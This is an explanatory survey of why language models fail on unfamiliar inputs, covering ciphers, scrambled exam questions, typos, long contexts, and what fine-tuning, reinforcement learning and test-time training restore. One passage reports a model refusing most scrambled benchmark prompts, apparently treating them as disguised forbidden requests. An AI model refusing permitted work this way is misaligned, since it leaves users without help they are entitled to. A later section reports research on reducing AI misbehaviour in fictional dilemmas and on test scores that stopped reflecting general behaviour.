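GPT-4's failure on rot-12 doesn't seem to come from shifting letters in the wrong direction. Rot-13 does have the additional advantage of avoiding that mistake, because the alphabet has 26 letters and a shift of 13 places gives the same result in either direction. But decoding rot-12 in the wrong direction would have produced gibberish, whereas GPT-4's answer was fluent English and its first four words had the right lengths.

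The probability of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" When the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", it decoded only 13%. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right describes how well a possible answer fits the cipher, and the second how common that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer really fits, so a perfect decoder would have no use for the second factor. But suppose a model's imperfect reading of a word favours the right answer by only 3 to 1, and a wrong answer is ten times as likely at that point in an English sentence. The combined odds are then 10 to 3 in favour of the wrong answer. If the reading had favoured the right answer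 by 1,000 to 1, it would have won by 100 to 1. (Nobody claims that the model multiplies these two numbers. The formula describes the problem that it learned to solve.)

The same preference affected arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These models answered without reasoning step by step, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable tasks are harder for them, not impossible. A chain of thought should help, because working through a cipher letter by letter makes decoding more reliable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on o1-preview. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as well as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), although using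 first letters is far more common.

o1-preview still did better when the correct output was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. When the sorting task was made harder by having every word start with the letter i, it was better at alphabetical order than reverse order. It also used more reasoning tokens to reach improbable answers. These figures are two years old, but they show that reasoning weakened the effect a good deal within about a year.

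### Words in pieces

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually builds its list of tokens by repeatedly joining the pairs of symbols that most often occur side by side. A common word like "least" is therefore normally a single token, but a strange spelling like "tsael", which is "least" backwards, splits into fragments that the model has rarely seen together.

Models can generally identify the letters in their tokens. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, they got 99.8% and 99.9% right. The difficulty probably comes from having to do this hundreds of times in a row. To read a reversed question, a model has to split every token into letters, put the letters in order and recognise the resulting words before it can start on the mathematics.

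*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the AIME 2024 questions in 13 ways that a short program can undo exactly.

| Type of change | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | Adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replacing words with their opposites; wrapping terms in meaningless labels, such as "3(p)" for p |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternating by line, by word or by character |
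| Reversal | Reversing the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters in each word |
| Text in a grid | Writing in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, back and forth along the rows, or up and down the columns |

The prompt gives the rule in plain English, including the meaning of any substituted words, and includes an instruction to restore the question before solving it. A fourteenth test leaves the question unchanged but puts a long series of other solved problems before it.

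The two snaking grids show how much the layout matters. "What is 27 + 15?" has 16 characters, and with dots for spaces it fills a four-by-four grid:

```
By rows      By columns
What         W.2?
.si.         hs75
27.+         ai.1
?51.         t.+.
```

In the grid on the left, every other row reads normally. In the one on the right, the text runs down the first column, up the second and so on, so neighbouring letters of a word are never adjacent in the text the model receives. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the questions written in rows but 65% of those written in columns. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model, fell from 16% to about 1%.

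Across all the transformations, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10%. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of 55% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. They handled substituted words fairly well, and most of their losses came from reversals and grids. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 both scored zero when the characters of two problems alternated and on the zigzag.

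Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 41.7%, mainly because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt to hide a forbidden request. Its score is therefore a very poor measure of how well it can read or reason.

The open-weight models' failures are harder to classify. The rewritten questions have to be decoded, and a drop caused by that extra work is not brittleness by the definition used here. Golikov and colleagues nevertheless regard the questions as no more difficult than the originals, since a person with pen and paper could decode them. The 32,000-token limit may also have contributed. On questions written around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens and got none right, so many of its answers were probably cut off. A model that could run code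 could undo any of these transformations in a few lines.

### What typing errors do to the activations

Typing errors also break words into unusual tokens, but tokenisation may not be the only reason that they cause trouble. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for a change in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Some features correspond to ideas that a person would recognise. Training the autoencoder minimises

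‖x − Dz‖² + λ · Σ z_i

where x is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each feature, and D converts the features back into activations. The first term penalises an inaccurate description and the second penalises one that uses too many features, with λ setting the balance between them.

In their cleanest experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no typos. The model read one character at a time, so typos could not change how the text was divided into tokens. When every word contained a typo, an autoencoder found nearly 30% more active features in the sixth of the model's eight layers than it did for the original stories. The researchers call the extra features spurious because the stories' meaning had not changed.

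They then added typing errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. With an error in just 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active features in Llama rose as its accuracy fell. (They could not look inside the two OpenAI models.)

Memorised answers may partly explain why so few misspellings did so much damage. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words were misspelled, but only another 6 when 75% were. On MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination, Llama lost just 7.4 points with 75% of the words misspelled, about half of what it lost on the original test with 5% misspelled.

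To measure how unfamiliar a text is, Suresh and colleagues combine the quality of the description with the rarity of the features:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the typical error on the training data and p_i is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature active in half of the examples adds nothing, because log(1) = 0, while one active in 1% adds 4.6 for each unit of strength. The small model's average score was 528 on its own stories and 569 when half the words had typing errors. Modern poetry scored 558 and Shakespeare 600, so by this measure Shakespeare's correct English was further from the training data than the misspelled stories.

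The extra features are a sign of unfamiliar text, but they may not cause the wrong answers. The autoencoder was also trained on ordinary text, so it may need more features to describe activations that are new to it, whether or not they confuse the model. A better test is to change the features and see whether the answers change. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts resembled its features on the clean versions. Its accuracy on questions about the error-filled transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on the clean versions also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap shrank by only about one point, so nearly all of the gain was a general improvement rather than a recovery of accuracy lost to the noise.

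*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this, because it reports less activity on harder and less familiar inputs. It measures the share of the total squared activation that comes from the largest 10% of the numbers in the model's last layer. For example, if one of ten numbers is 3 and the rest are 1, the largest has half the total, compared with 10% if all ten are equal. In several Qwen2.5 and Llama models, this share increased as mathematics problems got harder, as texts got longer, and when multiple-choice questions had 20 options instead of 10.

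Both results can be true because they measure different parts of the network. Suresh and colleagues counted features over a whole text in the middle layers, while Jin and colleagues looked at the last layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. A misspelled text could activate many stray features in the middle layers and still produce a sparse representation in the last one. But as Jin and colleagues say, their pattern appears only in averages over many questions, so it can't explain why a model got a particular question wrong.

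### Partial solutions and compounding errors

A model that has read a question correctly can still calculate the answer incorrectly. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied this with long multiplication, which breaks down into steps that are easy to check. To multiply 7 by 49, we work out 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then work out 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right when it first came out, and ChatGPT got 55%.

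Dziri and colleagues tested whether more training would teach a model the general method of multiplication. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every combination of numbers up to a certain size. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Showing it every intermediate step did not help with larger numbers, and neither did training it for far longer, which cost about $50,000 for one version and $40,000 for another.

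"Faith and Fate" concluded that the model was piecing together partial solutions from its training data. The researchers counted how often each intermediate result in the model's work, together with all the steps leading up to it, appeared in the training problems. These sequences were much more common when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. Of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% followed working that contained at least one mistake, so the written steps can't have produced those answers.

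A model can also get part of an answer from a shortcut, without learning to multiply. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 ends in 3.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 had not learned long multiplication, but the link with the training data is a correlation. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the model's activations and acknowledge that they couldn't see which earlier tokens it used. Some sequences of steps may be both common in the training problems and easy, for instance because they contain many zeros.

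They also sorted the mistakes by type. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 53, that is a local error, because the step itself is wrong. If the model then carries the 5 and correctly adds it to 28, the result of 33 is a propagation error, because the addition is right but one of its inputs is wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, so the models could mostly do single steps, but a few early mistakes made the later results wrong.

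Errors compound here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. With an error rate of ε per step, and errors that are independent and never corrected, the probability of getting through n steps is

(1 − ε)^n

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61) and 100 steps about 37% of the time. If a three-digit multiplication takes about 20 steps, an error rate of only 2.6% per step would produce GPT-4's 59% accuracy. The same calculation applies to the scrambled exam questions. A model that reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time would decode a 300-character question without a mistake about 74% of the time, but at 99% per character this falls to about 5%.

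Both assumptions behind the formula are questionable. Errors are often not independent. If a model uses a faulty method on 1% of problems and makes no errors on the rest, its average accuracy per step may also be about 99%, but it will solve 99% of the problems regardless of their length.

Correction matters even more. Dziri and colleagues allow for it in a second formula, which we can write as

s_n = (1 − ε) · s_(n−1) + c · (1 − s_(n−1))

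where s_n is the probability of being on the right track after n steps and c is the chance of recovering from an error at any one step. Over many steps, s_n approaches c / (c + ε). They expect c to be tiny, because they think of recovery as landing on the right value by luck, and in that case long problems are hopeless. But a reasoning model can go back and check its work, as R1-Zero learned to do in training. If ε is 0.01 and checking gives it a 10% chance of recovery at each step, its success rate levels off at 0.10 / 0.11, or 91%, even after thousands of steps. This is a generous picture of checking, but it shows that the collapse depends on the model being unable to notice its mistakes.

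### Attention and the model's own earlier reasoning

Checking and trying alternatives makes an answer longer, and the extra text may cause problems of its own. A transformer decides how much to draw on each earlier token through a mechanism called attention. For the token it is working on, it gives every earlier token j a score s_j for relevance and converts the scores into shares:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

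The attention mass on a passage is the sum of its tokens' attention shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, any mass that goes to old reasoning is unavailable for the current problem.

Suppose the current problem has 200 tokens and comes after 20,000 tokens of earlier work. If all tokens have equal attention scores, the problem receives 1% of the attention. If its tokens score 3 points higher than the rest, each counts about 20 times as much (e³ ≈ 20), and the problem's share rises to 17%. A lead of 6.8 points would raise it to 90%. More text makes the task harder, but a model can compensate if it has learned to score relevant tokens far enough above irrelevant ones.

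Golikov and colleagues believe that this dilution harms reasoning within a single answer. They put several unrelated, unscrambled AIME questions into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on it as more questions preceded it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with four questions than with one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy. The real drops may be larger, because the scoring accepted the right answer anywhere in the response and counted an answer as correct if the model ran out of tokens.

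Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, had already run a similar test on 34 models. They put between two and five AIME questions into a prompt, or more if the questions were easier, and scored all of the answers. The table shows accuracy on single questions and then on several at once. (MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.)

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
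| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 97.0 → 92.1 | 81.7 → 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5 → 95.5 | 94.6 → 89.0 | 72.9 → 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 → 93.1 | 90.0 → 82.4 | 73.3 → 49.7 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 → 93.9 | 95.0 → 86.6 | 79.2 → 34.1 |

R1 lost 29 points on the exam questions and almost nothing on the school word problems, even with up to 12 of them in a prompt. Raising the answer limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made hardly any difference, so the models were not simply running out of tokens.

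The extra questions clearly cause the drop in accuracy, because the researchers controlled how many to include. It is much less clear that they do so by diluting attention. The attention mass on earlier text tends to rise as that text gets longer, so it would rise as accuracy fell even if it did no harm. Each transformer layer also has many attention heads, and one head that finds the right token may be enough for a correct answer.

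Pan and colleagues favour another explanation, that reasoning models overthink and write far more than a problem needs. The format may also be unfamiliar. A model trained on one problem at a time may have learned roughly how long a whole answer should be, and so do too little work on each problem when given five. In that case the drop would be an ordinary effect of distribution shift.

One way to separate these explanations is to stop the model from attending to the extra text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports such a test on 1,000 MMLU questions padded to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant passages word for word in 970 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers masked the padding so the model couldn't attend to it. If this result holds, dilution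 of attention can't be the whole cause.

But masking may itself lower accuracy. It hides the padding while leaving the remaining tokens in their original positions, so the model has to work across a gap of thousands of empty positions, which never happens in training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compares visible and masked padding on a task of finding information in 32,000 tokens of text. Accuracy was between 96% and 99% with neutral padding left visible, and between 48% and 54% with the same padding masked. On MMLU, a small Qwen2.5 model scored 59.1% without padding. With about 4,000 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% when the padding was neutral text, 53.9% when that text was masked, and 36.0% when the padding was blank space.

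These results weaken the case against dilution but don't prove that it happens. Neutral text did little harm, but old solutions to exam questions contain the same kinds of symbols, equations and final answers as the current problem, and may well compete with it for attention. Researchers could test this by separately deleting the earlier solutions just before the model starts the last problem and replacing them with ordinary prose of the same length. If accuracy recovered in both cases, the content of the earlier solutions would be the cause, whereas if it recovered only after deletion, the cause would be their length.

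### Training or design

Pan and colleagues tested two versions of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had the same design but different training. One had learned to imitate R1's long solutions, and its score on MATH500 fell from 83.4% to 42.5% when it had to answer several questions at once. The other, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Exact, had further training to control the length of its reasoning, and its score fell only from 84.0% to 72.1%. Since the models share a design, most of the first model's drop was due to its training, although the design could still explain the remaining 12 points.

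The preference for probable text also comes mainly from training. Nothing in a transformer's design makes rot-13 easier than rot-12, and it would presumably do equally well on both if they were equally common in its training data. Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the concentrated activations they observed. When they trained a small transformer on invented facts, its activations became more concentrated early in training, then spread out again for the kinds of problem it had mastered but stayed concentrated for unfamiliar ones.

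Developers choose a model's tokenizer before pretraining. They could replace it without redesigning the network's layers, but the model's weights fit the tokens it was trained on, so a new tokenizer requires more training.

Dziri and colleagues note that their formulas for compounding errors apply to any system that solves a problem in many steps and sometimes gets one wrong, which would include a person doing long multiplication. They also concede that a transformer can in principle represent solutions to all the tasks they tested, so GPT-3's failure to learn multiplication does not show that the architecture prevents it. Other tasks may be beyond what a transformer can compute in a single pass, but showing this would take a formal proof.

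By design, a standard transformer's attention weights add up to 1, and the model can still attend to everything it has written. It can add a correction, but it can't delete the mistake. Golikov and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and recommend designs that let a model delete its earlier working. The resilience of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is evidence against this claim if those models use standard attention throughout. Their developers haven't published enough about the designs to tell, so the resilience could come from better training, greater size or a change to the attention mechanism.

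## What retraining restores

If a model's failures come mostly from its training, different training should be able to fix them. Retraining often does, but it may fix only the kinds of cases in the new data. To judge what retraining restores, we need to know how much the model also improves on other cases.

### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by training models from scratch. Their standard model is tiny, with four layers and about 68,000 weights. It learns two operations on four-letter strings, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. F1 is the rot-13 cipher, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL followed by F1 and F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

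The table shows how well four models applied F1 twice. The correct answer is always the original string, because two shifts of 13 places go once around the alphabet.

| Combinations in training | What is new in the test | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | Nothing | 100% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | The combination | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | The combination, and F1 as second step | 0% |
| F2 F2 | F1 itself | 0% |

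Nothing in the training data for the last row's model showed it what the label F1 means, so that row isn't evidence of brittleness. The failures in the middle rows are more interesting. Given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice, the model trained on F1 F2 correctly wrote UHFC as its first step, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU.

Even the 0.01% is probably luck. F1 and F2 both turn ANAN into NANA, so a model that wrongly applies F2 as its second step is sometimes right by accident. There are 26 strings of this kind, or 0.006% of the total, which rounds to 0.01%.

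Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong. For IGLLQ, it gave a four-letter answer, TYYV, instead of TYYDV.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought imitate patterns in the training data and are not real reasoning. The models certainly learned something narrower than the two operations. But in the second row of the table, every training example that began with F1 continued with F2, so "after F1, apply F2" and "read each label and do what it means" both fit the data perfectly. The model learned the first rule, which was the wrong one. A training set with dozens of operations in most of their possible combinations would have ruled it out.

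They also give a formula for the expected error on test data:

R_test ≤ R_train + Λ · Δ + a term for sampling error

Here R_train is the error on training data, Δ measures the distance between the two distributions, and Λ is a constant. The formula gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that error has to rise with distance; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. In the proof, Δ runs from 0 to 1 and Λ is twice the largest possible loss, so the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once Δ passes one half. When the test uses only combinations that are missing from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

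### A patch or a skill

Fine-tuning quickly restored accuracy on a new transformation when only about 0.015% of the data showed it. That is about 69 examples if the percentage refers to the full set of strings.

Zhao and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning a patch, "not a panacea", because it slightly enlarges the region in which the model works and does not help outside it. That seems right for new transformations, though the model did learn something. A model that can apply a transformation to hundreds of thousands of strings after seeing it applied to 69 others has not memorised its answers. It has learned one combination, but not the general procedure of reading labels. When the letters were new rather than the transformation, fine-tuning helped only if the new examples were close to the test strings.

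It is less clear how far results from these models apply to large ones. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights behaved similarly, which suggests that size alone does not help when the training data is this narrow. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter task. Both scored perfectly on the trained combination, but only 8.5% and 0.01% on new ones. After training on two-step problems, neither solved any one-step problems.

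This last result probably doesn't reflect a limit on what Qwen3-14B can do, since shifting four letters by 13 places is easier than many things the model does routinely. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in a single format, and it probably trained the model to treat every problem as having two steps. The experiment therefore shows how narrow training affects a capable model, but not how the same model would perform on a new letter puzzle without fine-tuning if the prompt explained the rules.

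### Imitation and trial and error

These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning might produce broader skills, because it rewards a correct result however the model reaches it. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads images as well as text.

One task is a card game in which the player must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, so a queen, a 6, a 5 and a 3 add up to 24. In the test, the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, so the same four cards need a different solution, such as 6 × (12 − 5 − 3). The other task is navigating city streets. The model learns to answer with compass directions, but in the test it must use "left" and "right" instead. Two further tests change only what the model sees. One switches from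 black cards to red, and the other from New York to other cities.

| Change in the test | Before | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

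With equal computation and the same starting point, reinforcement learning (RL) improved performance in every test, while supervised fine-tuning always reduced it. But RL's gain on the new card values was only three or four points, and its gains depended on feedback from a checking program. Accuracy under the new text rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking per problem, but by 0.5 points with one round.

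RL worked only when the starting model had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, every RL run failed because the original model rambled and the scoring program could not find an answer to reward. Too much supervised fine-tuning caused damage that RL could not undo.

Worse navigation alone would not explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute such collapses to training on instructions that never varied. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with the moves always named up, down, left and right. When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, a Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. When they kept the renamed prompt but accepted only the old words as answers, its success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had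 learned to ignore the move names in the prompt because they had never changed during training.

Naming the moves with random words in each training example fixed the problem, because the model then had to read the instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with larger puzzles. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
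|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to RL. The worked reasoning used for supervised fine-tuning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on each task with RL, so supervised fine-tuning also relied on RL. Lin, Sang and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests. RL still did better on the card game with five cards for one of the two models they trained.

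The amount of data matters as well. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on those from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did less well, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. Supervised fine-tuning on the same number of solutions, about 138,000, did as well as RL, even though about 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these incorrect solutions still contain correct steps.

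The model fine-tuned on the best training set did better than the model trained with RL. That set took 90% of its solutions from the RL model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. Larger sets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and the fine-tuned model used these methods more often on the other reasoning tasks. This fits the letter experiments, where models had too few combinations to learn from.

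Some of the gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned only on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the grader often couldn't find an answer. Part of RL's advantage may therefore come from keeping to a format the grader can read.

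Other differences between experiments also make it harder to compare imitation with RL. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists missing chains of thought, example answers of uneven quality, and small or early models. On present evidence, the variety of the training data matters more than the choice between imitation and RL. RL has the practical advantage of producing some of that variety itself, because the model tries each problem in several ways.

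### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

More varied training helps most when the test still requires something close to a trained skill. The OMEGA benchmark separates three ways a test can go beyond the trained skills: harder versions of the same problems, combinations of skills, and problems that need a new strategy. For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems, then measured its accuracy on new problems of the trained kind and on problems that went beyond them in that way.

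Among the new problems tested, retraining helped most with harder versions of the training problems. In their summary of the results, Sun and colleagues report that accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points on the trained kind of problem and 19 points on moderately harder ones. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 and 53 points, but on geometry by only 31 and 8. The gains shrank quickly as difficulty increased. For problems about greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, while training on the first four levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

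Retraining helped much less when problems combined skills. The model's accuracy on counting shapes in a rotated polygon rose nearly 70 points from 13%, and its accuracy on a problem about matching letter patterns rose from 6% to 22%. On problems that required two separately trained skills at once, most gains were around 6 points or less. Training on common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve accuracy on problems that combine them. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in the pair with a similar one.

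Training rarely produced new strategies. Accuracy on problems that tested for them mostly stayed near zero, and the one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy cases in which the old method still worked. In one set of problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the ordinary problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on those that call for a different approach.

The result is unsurprising, since GRPO, which was also used to train R1, strengthens only methods that a model already uses. But the model was small and received little training, and the result doesn't show that RL on a wide range of problems would also fail.

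R1 had far more RL, but its accuracy still fell as OMEGA's problems grew, from near perfect on the easiest levels towards zero on the hardest. The same happened to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. R1's written reasoning on the matrix problems shows that arithmetic mistakes were not the main cause of its decline. In its wrong answers, the share of text spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the first level to below 40% at the seventh, while guesses about the answer took up more of the text and the calculations became more accurate. In about 38% of its wrong answers to the easiest OMEGA problems, R1 had reached the right answer at some point and then changed it. Training that rewards careful calculation might recover some of these losses, since R1 evidently had the skill.

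### Training behaviour

Developers also use training to change how a model behaves, which raises the same question of how far the change generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. They measured misbehaviour partly with fictional dilemmas in which the model could act badly.

Training on cases that resembled the test dilemmas improved the score on those dilemmas but not the results of separate audits, so the score was no longer a good measure of general behaviour.

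Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas carried over much further, cutting its misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas to almost nothing even though giving advice is quite different from acting. This is probably because giving advice requires explaining why one course of action is better than another, and those reasons also apply in situations very different from the training examples. Documents explaining the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. These results come from certain older models and a particular set of tests, so they don't guarantee good behaviour in situations nobody has thought to test.

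### Forgetting

Retraining, whether by fine-tuning or RL, can also destroy abilities a model already had. The navigation model that fell from 80.8% to 1.3% could use "left" and "right" until fine-tuning taught it to answer only with compass directions. RL caused the 30-point drop on unusual matrix problems.

Supervised fine-tuning seems riskier than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues, cited by Lin, Sang and colleagues, found that it causes more forgetting and moves the model further from its original behaviour. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, which were already fairly probable, whereas an example written by someone else may require a larger change. The results of Hou and colleagues fit this explanation. With one solution per problem, the trained model did better on other kinds of reasoning after imitating a model derived from the same original network than after imitating the stronger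 Qwen3-14B.

Developers can also limit the change directly. A common form of RL maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))

where r is the reward for answer y to question x, and the logarithm compares the answer's probability under the new and old versions of the model. If training makes an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the model gives up 0.3 of its reward. A large β protects old abilities but makes new ones harder to learn.

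Lin, Sang and colleagues tried similar restraints to keep the model close to its original state during supervised fine-tuning. These helped with renamed instructions, but less than varied training prompts did, and they sometimes lowered accuracy on familiar puzzles and harder ones.

### Training on the test problem's own examples

Forgetting matters less if the model goes back to its old weights after each problem. Test-time training works this way. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) applied it to ARC-AGI-1, the coloured-grid puzzles, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*. Suppose a puzzle gives three pairs of grids that illustrate the hidden rule, and a fourth grid to transform. The procedure is roughly as follows:

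1. Hide the answer to one of the three pairs and treat it as a test question, with the other two pairs as examples. Doing this for each pair in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating and reflecting the grids or exchanging their colours. A square has eight orientations, counting reflections, so three puzzles become 24 before any change of colour.
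3. Train a small set of added weights on the practice puzzles, leaving the original weights alone.
4. Solve the real puzzle in several orientations, turn the answers back and take a vote.
5. Throw away the added weights and start again with the next puzzle.

Test-time training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same fine-tuned model without it. A model with 8 billion weights reached 53.0% on the public validation set of grid puzzles, and 61.9% when combined with a method that writes programs, which was about the human average. Test-time training on ten examples also raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, to 57.8%, from 50.5% with the same examples in the prompt.

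That last comparison is especially useful because both versions had the same information. The model with fixed weights could read the examples but benefited less from them. On the ARC puzzles, some of the improvement came from the transformed copies and the voting, which a model with fixed weights could also use.

Test-time training soon became standard among entrants to the ARC Prize competitions, which limit each team's computing power. The 2024 winners, the ARChitects, used it and scored 53.5% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The 2025 winners, NVARC, also used it and scored about 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

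Test-time training has requirements that many uses of a language model don't meet. The problem has to come with solved examples, and the user needs access to the weights and time to train. Akyürek and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model on similar puzzles before the brief update on each ARC puzzle. The update would be much less useful for a kind of task that the model had never been trained on.

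### Facts that the training data leaves out

No amount of training on the available text can teach a model to use a fact that the text does not contain. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test data, cannot do so either. In their work on omitted variables, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael distinguish two ways a relevant fact can go missing. The text may not include it (for example, who wrote the text), or the model may lose it when converting the text into numbers.

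Suppose novices and experts word their requests to a model identically, but experts want more detailed answers. The model's average loss is 0.1 on requests from novices and 0.5 on those from experts. Novices send 80% of the requests in the training data but only 20% of those in use. Because the wording is the same in training and use, importance weighting gives every example a weight of 1 and predicts an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The actual average loss in use is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42. Retraining with these weights would change nothing, and the developer would have no warning of the problem.

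Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael therefore calculate how large such an error could be:

error ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

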